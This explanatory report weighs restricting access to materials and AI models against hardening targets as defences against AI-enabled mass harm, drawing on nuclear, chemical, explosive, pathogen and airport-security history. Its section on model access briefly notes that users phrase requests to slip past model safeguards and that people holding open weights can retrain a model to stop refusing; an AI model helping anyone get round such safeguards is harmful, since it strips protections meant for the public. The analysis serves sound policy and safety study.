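# Access control versus fortification as defences against AI-enabled mass harm

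## What do access control and fortification mean?

Access control and fortification are two ways to protect a society from people who would use a dangerous technology to cause mass harm. Access control keeps would-be attackers from getting the tools, materials or knowledge they need. Fortification makes an attack fail, or do less damage, even when the attacker has everything needed to launch it. Governments use both, guarding enriched uranium and stockpiling vaccines and antibiotics in case someone starts an outbreak on purpose.

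Artificial intelligence has reopened the question of how much to rely on access control and how much on fortification. A capable AI model can supply expert knowledge to people without training, and a model, unlike uranium, is a file that a computer can copy in minutes. If such models spread, some of the barriers that have kept mass harm rare may fall, so it is important to know which would remain. Writers on this subject often use the same terms for different things, so the terms need careful definition.

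No agreed threshold separates mass harm from ordinary violence. Risk Management Solutions, a firm that models disasters for insurers, defines "macroterrorism" as an attack that could cause more than 100 deaths or 500 injuries, economic losses above $1 billion, or massive symbolic damage. RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, a study of how the United States might divide its counter-terrorism money, reproduces this definition. Symbolic damage is too vague to measure, but the other criteria give a usable minimum for mass harm. Much of the worry about AI concerns attacks far above that minimum, using biological or chemical weapons or targeting the computer systems that run power grids and hospitals.

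### From intent to damage

An attack has to get through several stages before it hurts anyone. A group that wants to black out a city starts with intent, then must acquire the capability, meaning the skill and tools to interfere with the grid. RAND counts people as a threat only when they have both intent and capability, since neither is enough to cause harm alone. Next the group makes an attempt, which may fail. If the attempt succeeds, the power goes off, and the damage depends on how long the outage lasts and whether the hospitals have generators.

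Access control is meant to stop people who intend harm from gaining the capability to cause it. Fortification acts later, by making an attack less likely to succeed or by reducing the damage. Fixing flaws in a power grid's software does the first, while backup generators and rehearsed repair plans do only the second. Policing, intelligence work and the threat of punishment belong to neither category. They discourage people from attacking or catch them before they try, and a society can maintain them whatever it decides about access control and fortification.

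In computer security, "access control" refers more narrowly to the rules about who may log in to a system. A power company that restricts its employees' accounts is protecting a target, so this report counts that as fortification. Here, a measure is access control if it keeps attackers from acquiring the means to cause harm, and fortification if it prevents or limits the harm from attackers who have those means.

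### Access to a model and access to a material

Access control takes two forms, which work very differently once AI is involved. Model access control restricts access to an AI model, while material access control restricts access to a physical input, such as enriched uranium, the precursors of explosives or synthetic DNA.

Developers control access to a model mainly by restricting its weights, the numbers that training produces and that the model uses to turn an input into an answer. Anyone who has the weights and the computers to run them can use the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes seven levels of access. At the most restrictive level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the next three, customers use it through an app, send it requests from their own software,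 or adapt it with further training, while the weights stay on computers that the developer controls. At the fifth level, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify the model. A well-known example of such an "open-weight" model is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The last two levels add the training data and code.

While the weights stay private, a developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for misuse. Users keep finding ways to phrase requests that get past these safeguards, and Bengio and colleagues report that such attempts still succeed at a high rate. But a developer who learns of a gap can fix it for every customer at once. A developer who publishes the weights loses this ability. People who have the file can retrain the model to stop refusing, the developer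 cannot reliably see what they do with it, and hosting sites can delete their own copies but not those on private disks.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. The frontier moves, so the term is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is in absolute terms. An attacker needs a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Once one model has reached that level, cheaper and more open models can reach it too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available.

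### Where the labels cross

Many writers on AI divide the defences differently. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a causal chain with five links: someone develops an AI capability, it diffuses to users, one of them uses it harmfully, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. The paper calls measures that act on development or diffusion capability-modifying. For example, a company can act on diffusion by offering a model only over the internet or releasing it in stages. The paper calls measures that act on later links adaptation, which it defines as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. It compares the two approaches to climate policy, where governments can cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

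Adaptation has three parts: avoiding, defending and remedying. Bernardi and colleagues illustrate all three with the example of a criminal who tries to steal sensitive files from an arms manufacturer by using AI to write deceptive emails tailored to each recipient.

- The company can avoid the harmful use by making its employees' names and contact details hard to find.
- Supposing the emails arrive, it can defend itself by training staff to recognise them and by installing software that flags them.
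- Supposing the criminal gets in regardless, false documents planted among the real ones are a remedy, since they make the stolen files less useful to a foreign state that buys them.

In this scheme, defence and remedy are both fortification. Avoidance is harder to classify because it covers different kinds of measures. Bernardi and colleagues include both the threat of punishment and limits on the resources that a harmful act requires. When the resource is physical, such limits are material access control. They therefore draw their main dividing line with model access control on one side, and material access control and fortification on the other.

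The screening of DNA orders can count as access control or as resilience, depending on how the terms are defined. Researchers buy made-to-order DNA from commercial suppliers, and leading suppliers check the orders for dangerous sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) recommends making such checks compulsory to prevent illicit access to biological agents. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls DNA synthesis a critical control point between designing something on a computer and physically making it. On both accounts, screening is access control over a material. Yet Bengio and colleagues list it under societal resilience, along with identity checks on customers, quarantines and stockpiles of medicine. This is consistent with their definition of resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, since they count anything that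 makes a shock less likely as resistance. Bernardi and colleagues instead use resilience to mean a society's capacity to keep adapting.

| Measure | Kind of defence | In the scheme of Bernardi and colleagues | In the scheme of Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a model's weights private | Model access control | Diffusion intervention | A level of model access, outside resilience |
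| Screening DNA orders | Material access control | Avoidance, by their definition | Resilience: resist |
| Finding and mending software flaws | Fortification | Defence | Resilience: resist |
| Backup systems that keep services running | Fortification | Remedy | Resilience: absorb |

The claim that resilience is the only defence left once powerful models are free to download can be weak or strong, depending on what "resilience" includes. If it includes checks on DNA orders, the claim is nearly true by definition, because the word then covers almost everything that still works after the models have spread. The claim is much stronger if resilience means only vaccines, clean air and patched software, and it would be wrong about any attack that still needs a scarce material which a supplier can withhold. Readers who accept the weak version can easily end up committed to the strong one.

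### Counting attacks

A simple calculation shows how the defences trade off against one another:

*expected successful attacks = (people with intent) × (share who obtain the capability) × (chance that an attempt succeeds)*

*expected harm = expected successful attacks × damage per success*

Both forms of access control lower the second factor in the first line, the share who obtain the capability. Fortification lowers the third factor or the damage per success, or both.

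In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people would like to carry out a certain kind of attack. Each year, 1% of them acquire the means, each of those makes one attempt, and 10% of attempts succeed, so ten people try and one succeeds. If a freely available AI model raises the share who acquire the means to 10%, a hundred people try each year and ten succeed.

Fortification alone can bring successful attacks back to one a year, but only by cutting the success rate from 10% to 1% at every target the hundred attackers might choose. A material control can achieve the same reduction if the attack depends on a scarce ingredient and suppliers turn away ninety of the hundred. Turning away nine in ten of the ninety newcomers, but none of the original ten, would still leave nineteen attackers and about two successes a year.

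The effects of the two defences also multiply. If suppliers turn away two applicants in three and fortification cuts the success rate to 3%, there is again about one success a year, with each defence improving only threefold. Even if nobody can reduce the number of successes, cutting the damage from each one to a tenth would return expected harm to its old level.

Expected harm is an average, which makes it an awkward measure of catastrophes. An average of 100 deaths a year could mean 100 deaths every year or a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of a million deaths, and a government might reasonably pay more to prevent the second. RAND uses averages for simplicity but acknowledges the objection that they often misrepresent the risk of rare and extreme events. Estimating the extremes is also difficult, because there are so few historical cases that the estimates rest heavily on assumptions.

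The calculation is related to a formula long used in security work. FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the American emergency-management agency, gives it as risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. In RAND's version, threat is the probability of an attack on a particular target, by a particular method, within a set period. Vulnerability is the probability that such an attack causes damage if it happens, and consequence is the expected amount of damage when it does. For example, an ordinary hotel is more vulnerable to a car bomb than a fortified military base, even if attackers are equally likely to target either, because the bomb is more likely to cause serious damage at the hotel. Threat is made up of intent and capability, so access control aims to reduce threat, while fortification aims to reduce vulnerability and consequence.

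### Attackers who respond

Multiplying the factors gives a trustworthy answer only if changing one does not affect the others, or if the analyst adjusts for the connection. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008) that the formula does not account for correlations among its terms, and that assigning probabilities to the acts of intelligent opponents can mislead when those opponents adapt to what they see.

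If five of ten equally valuable targets are impregnable and the other five are wide open, average vulnerability is one half. Attackers who choose at random succeed half the time. Attackers who can tell which targets are open attack only those and succeed every time, so hardening five targets has not reduced the number of successful attacks. Security researchers use the term "substitution" for this kind of switch to another target or method. How often real attackers manage it has to be judged from the historical record.

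The invented figures above have the same weakness. If defenders cut the success rate of one method to 1%, but the same hundred people could use another that works 5% of the time, they may switch, and five will succeed instead of the one the formula predicts. The formula can also overestimate the harm, because strong defences may persuade some of the thousand that an attack is not worth the trouble, so fortification lowers the threat as well. And an AI model that makes attacks easier might tempt people who would otherwise never have considered one, raising both the number with intent and the share who are able.

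What attackers can find out also matters. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker choosing between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. Without any defence, either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can afford a heavy defence against one plan, which would cut deaths from that plan to 100,000, or a light defence against both, which would cut deaths from either to 200,000. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose plan B because it is more likely to succeed, so the defender would spend the whole budget defending against it.

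But suppose the attacker can discover in advance whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and the attacker goes ahead with B, and a 40% chance that it would not, and the attacker falls back on A. Defending only against B now saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. The defender's estimates of the two plans have not changed, so the better choice depends on what the attacker can learn before acting, which the formula does not include.

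The US National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepts threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sensible way of breaking risk into parts, but judges their product "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. The product works well for floods, and engineers were using it on the Thames in the nineteenth century. It works there because the height of a levee has no effect on how much rain falls. A terrorist, however, may well take the height of the levee into account when choosing where to strike.

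Cox recommends replacing the product with a two-level model. The defender works out the attacker's best reply to each available defence, then picks the defence whose best reply does the least harm. This is hard if the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants or has found out. For that case, Brown and Cox suggest considering a range of probabilities the attacker might plausibly act on, and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across that range.

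Attackers can also look for ways around access control, but changing targets won't help them. An attacker who finds one building well guarded can try the building next door, whereas one who cannot get an ingredient that every version of a weapon requires has to find another supplier or another weapon. Controlling a material is therefore more effective when it has few substitutes and when an attacker could do much less harm with them.

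## When has restricting dangerous materials or knowledge prevented mass harm?

Access control has worked best for nuclear weapons, which depend on a material that very few organisations can make. It has worked worst when it restricted information alone, and controls on chemical weapons, explosives and pathogens have had mixed results. These differences suggest that access control succeeds when attackers need a scarce physical input, few people need that input for lawful work, and attackers cannot quickly find a substitute that does as much harm.

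### Nuclear weapons

Every nuclear weapon contains fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Producing either takes large industrial plants. The lawful users are mostly governments, power companies and research laboratories, few enough for an inspector to list. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody was diverting material from their power stations and laboratories. In 2024, the IAEA applied these checks, called safeguards, for 190 states. Its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites.

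Governments also kept bomb designs secret, and in the spring of 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began to test how much protection that secrecy gave. It asked two young physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to play the scientists of the "Nth country", which was analysts' term at the time for whichever country got the bomb next. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined a year later. None of them had designed a weapon, and they could use only unclassified sources.

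According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified American records, the laboratory let them communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because an experienced designer might have given away that they were on the right track just by raising an eyebrow. By the end of 1966, after three person-years of work, they had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to build. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the experiment's summary report, told them it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

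Nobody built the device, and the three were not typical physicists. They ranked in the top quartile of Americans with physics doctorates, and they could use the laboratory's computers. When an official asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested not. Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, the three also knew that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of published research on explosives and reactors, so secrecy was presumably a weaker barrier by 1964 than it had been in 1945.

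Obtaining the material was a much bigger obstacle than designing the weapon. In the costing that accompanied the experiment, the largest expense was producing plutonium. The plant would cost about $60 million to build, in 1960s money, and about $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. A small country could find three good physicists far more easily than it could build, operate and hide a reactor and processing works.

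President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today. Access control explains only part of this, since many countries that could have built weapons relied on an ally's protection or decided that the bomb was not worth building. No terrorist group is known to have obtained enough fissile material for a bomb.

Smugglers have tried to trade in nuclear and radioactive material. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that the agency counted 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025 in which such material was outside regulatory control. Of these, 359 (nearly 8%) probably involved trafficking or malicious use. Fewer still involved the kind of material needed for a nuclear bomb. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* gives an earlier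 count, in which 12 of 290 trafficking incidents involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium. These figures exclude any smuggling that governments missed or chose not to report.

Safeguards have done less well against determined states. The IAEA has concluded that Iran ran an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s, partly with undeclared material, and it cannot tell whether that material is still outside its supervision. In November 2025, the head of the IAEA (2025) told its board that Iran had yet to report on the nuclear facilities hit by military attacks that June and the material in them. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

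Inspectors can discover that a country is cheating, but stopping it takes diplomacy, sanctions or force. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that the burdens of nuclear nonproliferation have included decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They oppose a similar policy for AI but accept that nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable, because it is hard to build a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium.

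### Chemical weapons

Controls on chemical weapons have to accommodate far more lawful users, because many of the chemicals a weapon-maker would want also go into pesticides, plastics and medicines. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the weapons themselves and requires member countries to declare the plants that handle listed chemicals and to admit inspectors. The Australia Group, a group of exporting countries, coordinates export licences for such chemicals and related equipment.

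The Chemical Weapons Convention has had a large effect on states. In 2023 inspectors confirmed that its members had destroyed the last of their declared stockpiles. A government could still lie in its declaration, as Syria's did. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons.

The evidence on terrorists comes mainly from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult. It released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people and injuring hundreds, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen and injuring thousands. The cult was the first terrorist group to use chemical weapons successfully, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* (2018). Both attacks came before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, so they cannot show whether it works.

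The case does show a weakness in any control that relies on knowing the customer. The cult bought chemicals and equipment through companies it owned, so its suppliers thought they were dealing with an ordinary business. A supplier who asked for proof that the buyer was a registered company would have received it.

The cult also tried to make biological weapons, but its 1993 anthrax attack in the Kameido district of Tokyo failed. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* contrasts the failure of the biological programme with the success of the chemical attacks. The two programmes had largely the same people, money and intentions behind them, so the difference in results needs another explanation.

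### Tacit knowledge as an unplanned control

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a study of the cult that drew on interviews with its members. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that, at the launch of the first edition, he attributed the difference between the cult's chemical and biological work to skill. A trained chemist could follow a recipe, he said, but biology required "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". The second edition, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), examined the cult's difficulties further with the help of key insiders.

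Sociologists call this kind of skill tacit knowledge. People acquire it by doing a task, usually beside someone who can already do it, and written instructions leave most of it out. A bread recipe gives quantities and times, but a baker learns to tell when dough is ready by handling it. Scientific papers can leave out a lot of this knowledge even when experts write for other experts, because authors do not write down what they expect their readers to know.

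Frank made a similar point when he introduced the Nth Country briefings. He argued that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to pass on. Many people after the Second World War had believed that the secret of the atomic bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper. The National Security Archive connects his remark with a 1995 article by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi on tacit knowledge in weapons design. Designers learn judgement partly through review by senior colleagues, which documents can't provide.

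This account is in some tension with the experiment, in which three outsiders produced a credible design without such colleagues. But they only had to produce a design on paper. A country that wanted the weapon would also have needed people who could machine plutonium and run a reactor, and the experiment did not test how hard it would have been to learn those skills from books.

The need for tacit knowledge worked as access control because it limited how many people could act on an intention to cause mass harm. Learning to handle pathogens took years, usually in an institution where supervisors and colleagues could notice odd behaviour. A group without the skill had to recruit a specialist or spend time and money on failed attempts. Lawful researchers lost nothing, since they learned the skill in their normal training, and the government had nothing to enforce.

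For the same reasons, no agency can tighten the control when the threat grows. It has never stopped anyone already trained, and better tools can weaken it. If a laboratory kit makes a delicate step routine, a newcomer no longer needs the skill the step used to require. An AI model that answered questions during lab work might have a similar effect, though it could not provide hands-on practice.

It is uncertain how much protection the need for tacit knowledge gave, because the best evidence comes from a single cult, Aum. The cult could have failed with biological weapons for other reasons, such as poor management or a bad choice of methods. Even so, few other cases allow a comparison of two kinds of weapon within one organisation.

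### Explosives

Access control is much harder for homemade explosives, because people use the ingredients every day on farms, in homes and in industry. In April 1995 a truck bomb made with fertiliser destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Congress did not order national controls on sales of the fertiliser, ammonium nitrate, until 2007. Chemical Facility Security News (2017) reported that the Department of Homeland Security was still trying to write workable rules in August 2016, when it commissioned an outside review.

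The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) concluded that restricting one chemical could not adequately reduce the threat, because bomb-makers had too many alternatives and a history of using them. In Northern Ireland, the authorities restricted individual chemicals in response to particular bombings, but the Provisional IRA changed its tactics and kept causing the same amount of damage.

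The committee therefore sorted 28 chemicals into three priority groups and recommended controlling several together. It warned that chemicals in the lower-priority groups could become more important at any time. Even a complete set of controls would leave gaps, because a large majority of explosives incidents in the United States involved commercially made products rather than homemade mixtures. Attackers could also switch to knives, guns or vehicles.

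A control can still save lives when an attacker switches weapons. A man who attacks with a knife instead of a truck bomb will probably kill far fewer people. The controls in Northern Ireland failed because the IRA could switch to another bomb that was just as destructive.

Enforcement was weakest in retail sales. American federal rules concentrated on imports, factories, storage and bulk transport, while sales to individuals got little attention, especially online, where the seller never meets the buyer. The National Academies found that manufacturers often did not know where their chemicals went. For example, one consumer product containing ammonium nitrate was on sale even though none of the chemical's producers sold it to the product's makers.

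In Norway, Anders Breivik registered a farm business so that he could buy fertiliser without looking suspicious, much as the Aum cult had used companies to make its purchases look legitimate. Suppliers sold to him as they would to any farmer. In July 2011 he set off a bomb in Oslo that killed eight people, then shot dead 69 more at a youth camp.

The European Union tightened its rules in 2019. Members of the public may no longer buy certain chemicals above set concentrations, except where a country issues licences. Sellers must check a business customer's identity, trade and intended use, and report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. These checks make it harder to pose as a farmer, but they cannot exclude a buyer who runs one of the EU's roughly nine million real farms.

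There is little evidence on the effect of such rules. Before the 2019 regulation took effect, the National Academies cited preliminary signs that earlier European controls had reduced the quantity of these chemicals on the market and that investigators had become better able to follow up suspicious incidents. The controls also placed some burden on businesses and ordinary users. These signs do not show whether the controls reduced attacks. A period without attacks is also poor evidence that restrictions are working, because the United States had seen no major vehicle bombing since the 1990s despite its patchy retail controls.

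Controls on explosives may be more useful for detecting attackers than for stopping them from buying what they need. The police get a name when a shop refuses or reports a purchase, but they learn nothing from a purchase at an unmonitored shop, even if the buyer makes mistakes that any trained seller would notice.

### Pathogens

A 1995 case in Ohio shows how a supplier's suspicion can help. Larry Wayne Harris, who had microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria from a collection that supplies microbes to laboratories. He claimed to run a laboratory, which was in fact his home, and the collection sent the bacteria. No American law prohibited him from acquiring them. But when he rang to complain about the delay, what he said about his plans alarmed the staff, who alerted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Police found the vials unopened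 in his car, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

Stephen Morse, a CDC scientist who co-chaired the committee that responded to the case, recounts this history in *Pathogen Security* (2015). Under a law Congress passed in 1996, laboratories had to register from 1997 before sending or receiving any of 42 dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. Laboratories that only kept them did not have to register.

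That omission mattered in the autumn of 2001, when someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores that killed five people and sickened 17 others. The FBI asked for a list of laboratories that held the strain, but the list was probably incomplete because it covered only those that had transferred the bacterium since April 1997. Congress then made laboratories register if they possessed the agents, even if they never transferred them. It also barred several categories of people from access and required a security check on everyone who would handle the agents.

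The 2001 anthrax attack is also the best-known failure of trust in lawful users. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who studied anthrax at an Army laboratory, had acted alone. He died before trial, so no court tested the case. The department also acknowledged an expert committee's finding that science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the official account is right, the attacker handled anthrax as part of his job and did not need a false company or letterhead to get it. The authorities later added continuing checks on people with access to the 13 most dangerous agents.

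By its own figures, the Federal Select Agent Program recorded no thefts from 2004 to 2010 or in 2024. The earlier finding comes from a review of 727 incident reports, cited by Morse. One sample went missing in 3,412 transfers during that period, and the FBI concluded that a shipping facility had destroyed it. In 2024 the program had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 active security assessments, and it denied access to 18 people.

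These numbers are reassuring about the laboratories, but they are weak evidence that the rules prevented attacks. Nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without them, or whether any of the 18 meant harm. Theft of bacteria is also harder to detect than theft of uranium. An inspector can weigh uranium and compare the result with the records, but bacteria multiply, so counting vials is a poor way to tell whether someone has taken a sample.

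The rules may have made research more expensive. One analysis compared the number of papers published per million dollars of funding before and after 2002.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium (regulated) | 17 | 3 | Down 82% |
| Ebola virus (regulated) | 14 | 6 | Down 57% |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | Down 35% |

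Papers on the unregulated bacterium also became more expensive. After adjusting for that trend, the number of papers per dollar fell by a further factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola. Morse cautions against attributing all of the decline to the rules, because animal experiments and high-security laboratories had become more expensive and the analysis did not account for changes in the kind of research. Funding also rose after 2001, and the total number of papers on the regulated organisms increased.

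Scientists had mixed opinions of the rules. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of researchers on select agents said they had spent research money on security upgrades, and over 20% said the rules were affecting their collaborations. Yet in a later survey, 93.4% agreed that these agents should be regulated. Morse helped create the system, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but he reports the complaints in some detail.

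A more basic limitation is that many select agents occur in nature, so a person with some microbiological training can isolate them without access to a registered laboratory. Controlling access to laboratory stocks protects much better against smallpox, which no longer infects anyone and whose known stocks are held in one secure laboratory in Russia and one in the United States.

A paper from the University of Alberta weakened that protection in January 2018 by describing how researchers had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, two of them, Noyce and Evans (2018), accepted that a method for assembling horsepox could also be used for smallpox, and that guarding existing stocks was no longer enough to secure any virus. Other scientists had reconstructed poliovirus in 2002, but horsepox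 was the largest virus anyone had assembled.

Virologists disagreed about how much difference the paper had made. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* argued that it had reduced uncertainty for anyone who wanted to recreate smallpox, and that publishing the full details in one place was ill-advised. It quoted Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist and World Health Organization adviser, who said the paper contained things he would not have known how to do. In *Synthetic viruses*, Volker Thiel (2018) took the concern seriously but saw no major change in the likelihood that smallpox would return. Thiel had been the horsepox paper's academic editor, so he had an interest in defending its publication.

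Noyce and Evans defended their work by citing tacit knowledge. They wrote that it still required advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have, and that published methods leave out details that experts take for granted. This defence is plausible, but it makes the safety of publication depend on a barrier that nobody manages. Noyce and Evans also reported that the price of synthetic genes had fallen about 250-fold in ten years. They favoured regulating the products of the technology, including possession of the virus and of large parts of its genome, and finding ways to intercept the materials, as DNA order screening already aims to do.

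### Knowledge with no material attached

Information is the hardest thing to restrict, because it is easy to copy and the original owner still has it afterwards. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon under its export rules, because it feared that criminals and foreign governments would use the software to hide their communications. It also proposed that encryption products include a way for officials to read private messages, and it opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software.

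Opponents printed the source code of an encryption program on T-shirts to show how odd it was to treat text as a munition. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, see the episode as a warning about restricting technologies with wide benefits. It is less useful as evidence about mass harm, since encryption protects messages and does not kill people, but it does show how hard it is to enforce restrictions on something that is easy to copy and that nearly everyone has a lawful use for.

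Bomb-making instructions have fewer lawful uses, but an attempt to ban them met similar difficulties. After the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that Congress eventually passed applies only to people who knowingly help a crime with their instructions, so it does not restrict the general supply of information. In 2018 the National Academies still described the necessary information as easy to find online.

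The dispute over bird flu in 2011 and 2012 was about a much smaller body of knowledge. Two research teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, had made versions of the H5N1 virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

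Flu specialists around the world wanted those details, partly to help them recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, participants could find no practical way to share the details only with the right people. The board reversed its advice after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared by June. Secrecy was feasible at first because only a few research groups had the information, but it failed over the question of who else should have access.

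Governments have kept some information secret for much longer. The US Department of Energy still withholds most of the Nth Country reports, more than half a century after the experiment. Few people outside weapons laboratories need a bomb design for lawful work, so continued secrecy does society little harm. Secrecy can also help even where fissile material is the main barrier. The experiment's three physicists believed that their bomb would work without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon, which is far more powerful, without testing.

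### Testing the conditions

Comparing the cases shows how closely the results follow the three conditions. Separating smallpox from pathogens that occur in nature is useful because the same American rules cover both, but smallpox is scarcer.

| Case | Is there a scarce physical input? | How many lawful users? | How easily can attackers substitute? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, fissile material | Few | No substitute for a nuclear explosion | Slow spread among states, no known terrorist bomb |
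| Chemical weapons | Partly | Many companies | Some alternatives | Declared stockpiles destroyed, deadly sarin attacks by a cult in 1994 and 1995 |
| Homemade explosives | No | Millions | Easily | Bombers switched ingredients or posed as businesses |
| Pathogens found in nature | No | Hundreds of laboratories | Other agents and natural sources | No recent reported thefts, an insider attack in 2001 |
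| Smallpox | Yes, until synthesis became possible | Two laboratories | Synthesis, with great skill | No known case since 1978 |
| Published knowledge | No | Very many | Other copies | Governments dropped or narrowed most restrictions |

Scarcity appears to matter most to whether restrictions prevent mass harm. The two clear cases of a scarce input, fissile material and smallpox stocks, have the best records. Enriching uranium is still a large industrial undertaking, but scarcity can disappear. Gene synthesis, for example, became cheap within a few decades of its invention. A government that relies on an input being scarce therefore has to keep checking whether a new technology can make it.

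The fewer lawful users there are, the more carefully each one can be checked. A programme with 230 registered organisations can inspect most of them in a year and ask the FBI about each employee. A fertiliser seller has only a few minutes and the customer's paperwork to judge a buyer. Careful checks can still fail, as the anthrax letters showed, but becoming a trusted scientist would take an attacker much longer than registering a farm.

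Easy substitution can defeat even a well-enforced control, as it did in Northern Ireland. Nuclear weapons are the opposite extreme, because hardly any other weapon would destroy a city. Controlling fissile material therefore prevents most of the harm, even if terrorist groups that cannot get it always attack with another weapon instead.

A downloadable AI model meets all three conditions poorly. It is information, it has many lawful users, and a person who loses access to one model can try another. Kapoor and Narayanan argue on similar grounds that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, although advanced training chips come closest. Controlling the materials for a weapon could still be worthwhile after a model has spread, if those materials meet the conditions.

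The historical record may also make official controls look more effective than they were, because attackers needed tacit knowledge as well as materials. Rules against buying pathogens and a shortage of people able to use them would both keep attacks rare, so the low number of attacks does not show how much each contributed. If the shortage of skill prevented most attacks, the rules have never been tested against a large number of capable attackers. They could then perform much worse than their record suggests if AI made the skill common, even if every laboratory kept its pathogens secure.

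## When has hardening targets worked, and how did attackers respond?

Hardening has worked well against the specific attacks it was designed to stop. Its effect on total harm is harder to judge, because some attackers switched to targets or methods that no defence covered. Airport security in the 1970s is the most informative case, because researchers have counts of both hijackings and the other attacks terrorists could have chosen instead.

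### Metal detectors

Hijackings worldwide averaged more than 16 a quarter before 1973, according to *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003). American airports began using metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports in other countries soon followed. Although screening is a kind of access control at the target, it counts as fortification under the definitions given earlier, because it limits what passengers can carry on board without stopping them from owning guns.

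Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested how metal detectors and five other policies affected transnational terrorism (attacks involving more than one country) between 1968 and 1988. They counted hijackings, other hostage-takings, assassinations and further types of attack separately for each quarter. They then used a vector autoregression with intervention analysis, a model that predicts each count from the recent history of all the counts and estimates how far each one shifted once a policy began. Because it models the counts together, it can show whether kidnappings tend to rise as hijackings fall.

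Hijackings fell by 14 a quarter after the detectors arrived, but hostage-takings away from aircraft rose by almost 12 a quarter and assassinations by 7, in the figures that Sandler later quoted from the study. These changes add up to five extra attacks a quarter, but that total is a misleading measure of the detectors' effect because it leaves out threats and incidents involving diplomats, both of which fell, and treats a kidnapping and a murder as equal.

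Casualties would be a better measure, and by that measure the switch from hijacking looks bad. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) reports that terrorists mainly turned to kidnapping, which caused more casualties than hijacking did in the 1970s. Terrorists could easily substitute one for the other because both could bring ransom, the release of prisoners and heavy press coverage.

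Hijackers also began to carry weapons that metal detectors could not detect, and hijackings then rose again between 1978 and 1981. Sandler criticises governments for reacting slowly, and points out that press reports of a new trick let other groups copy it.

### Which hijackers gave up

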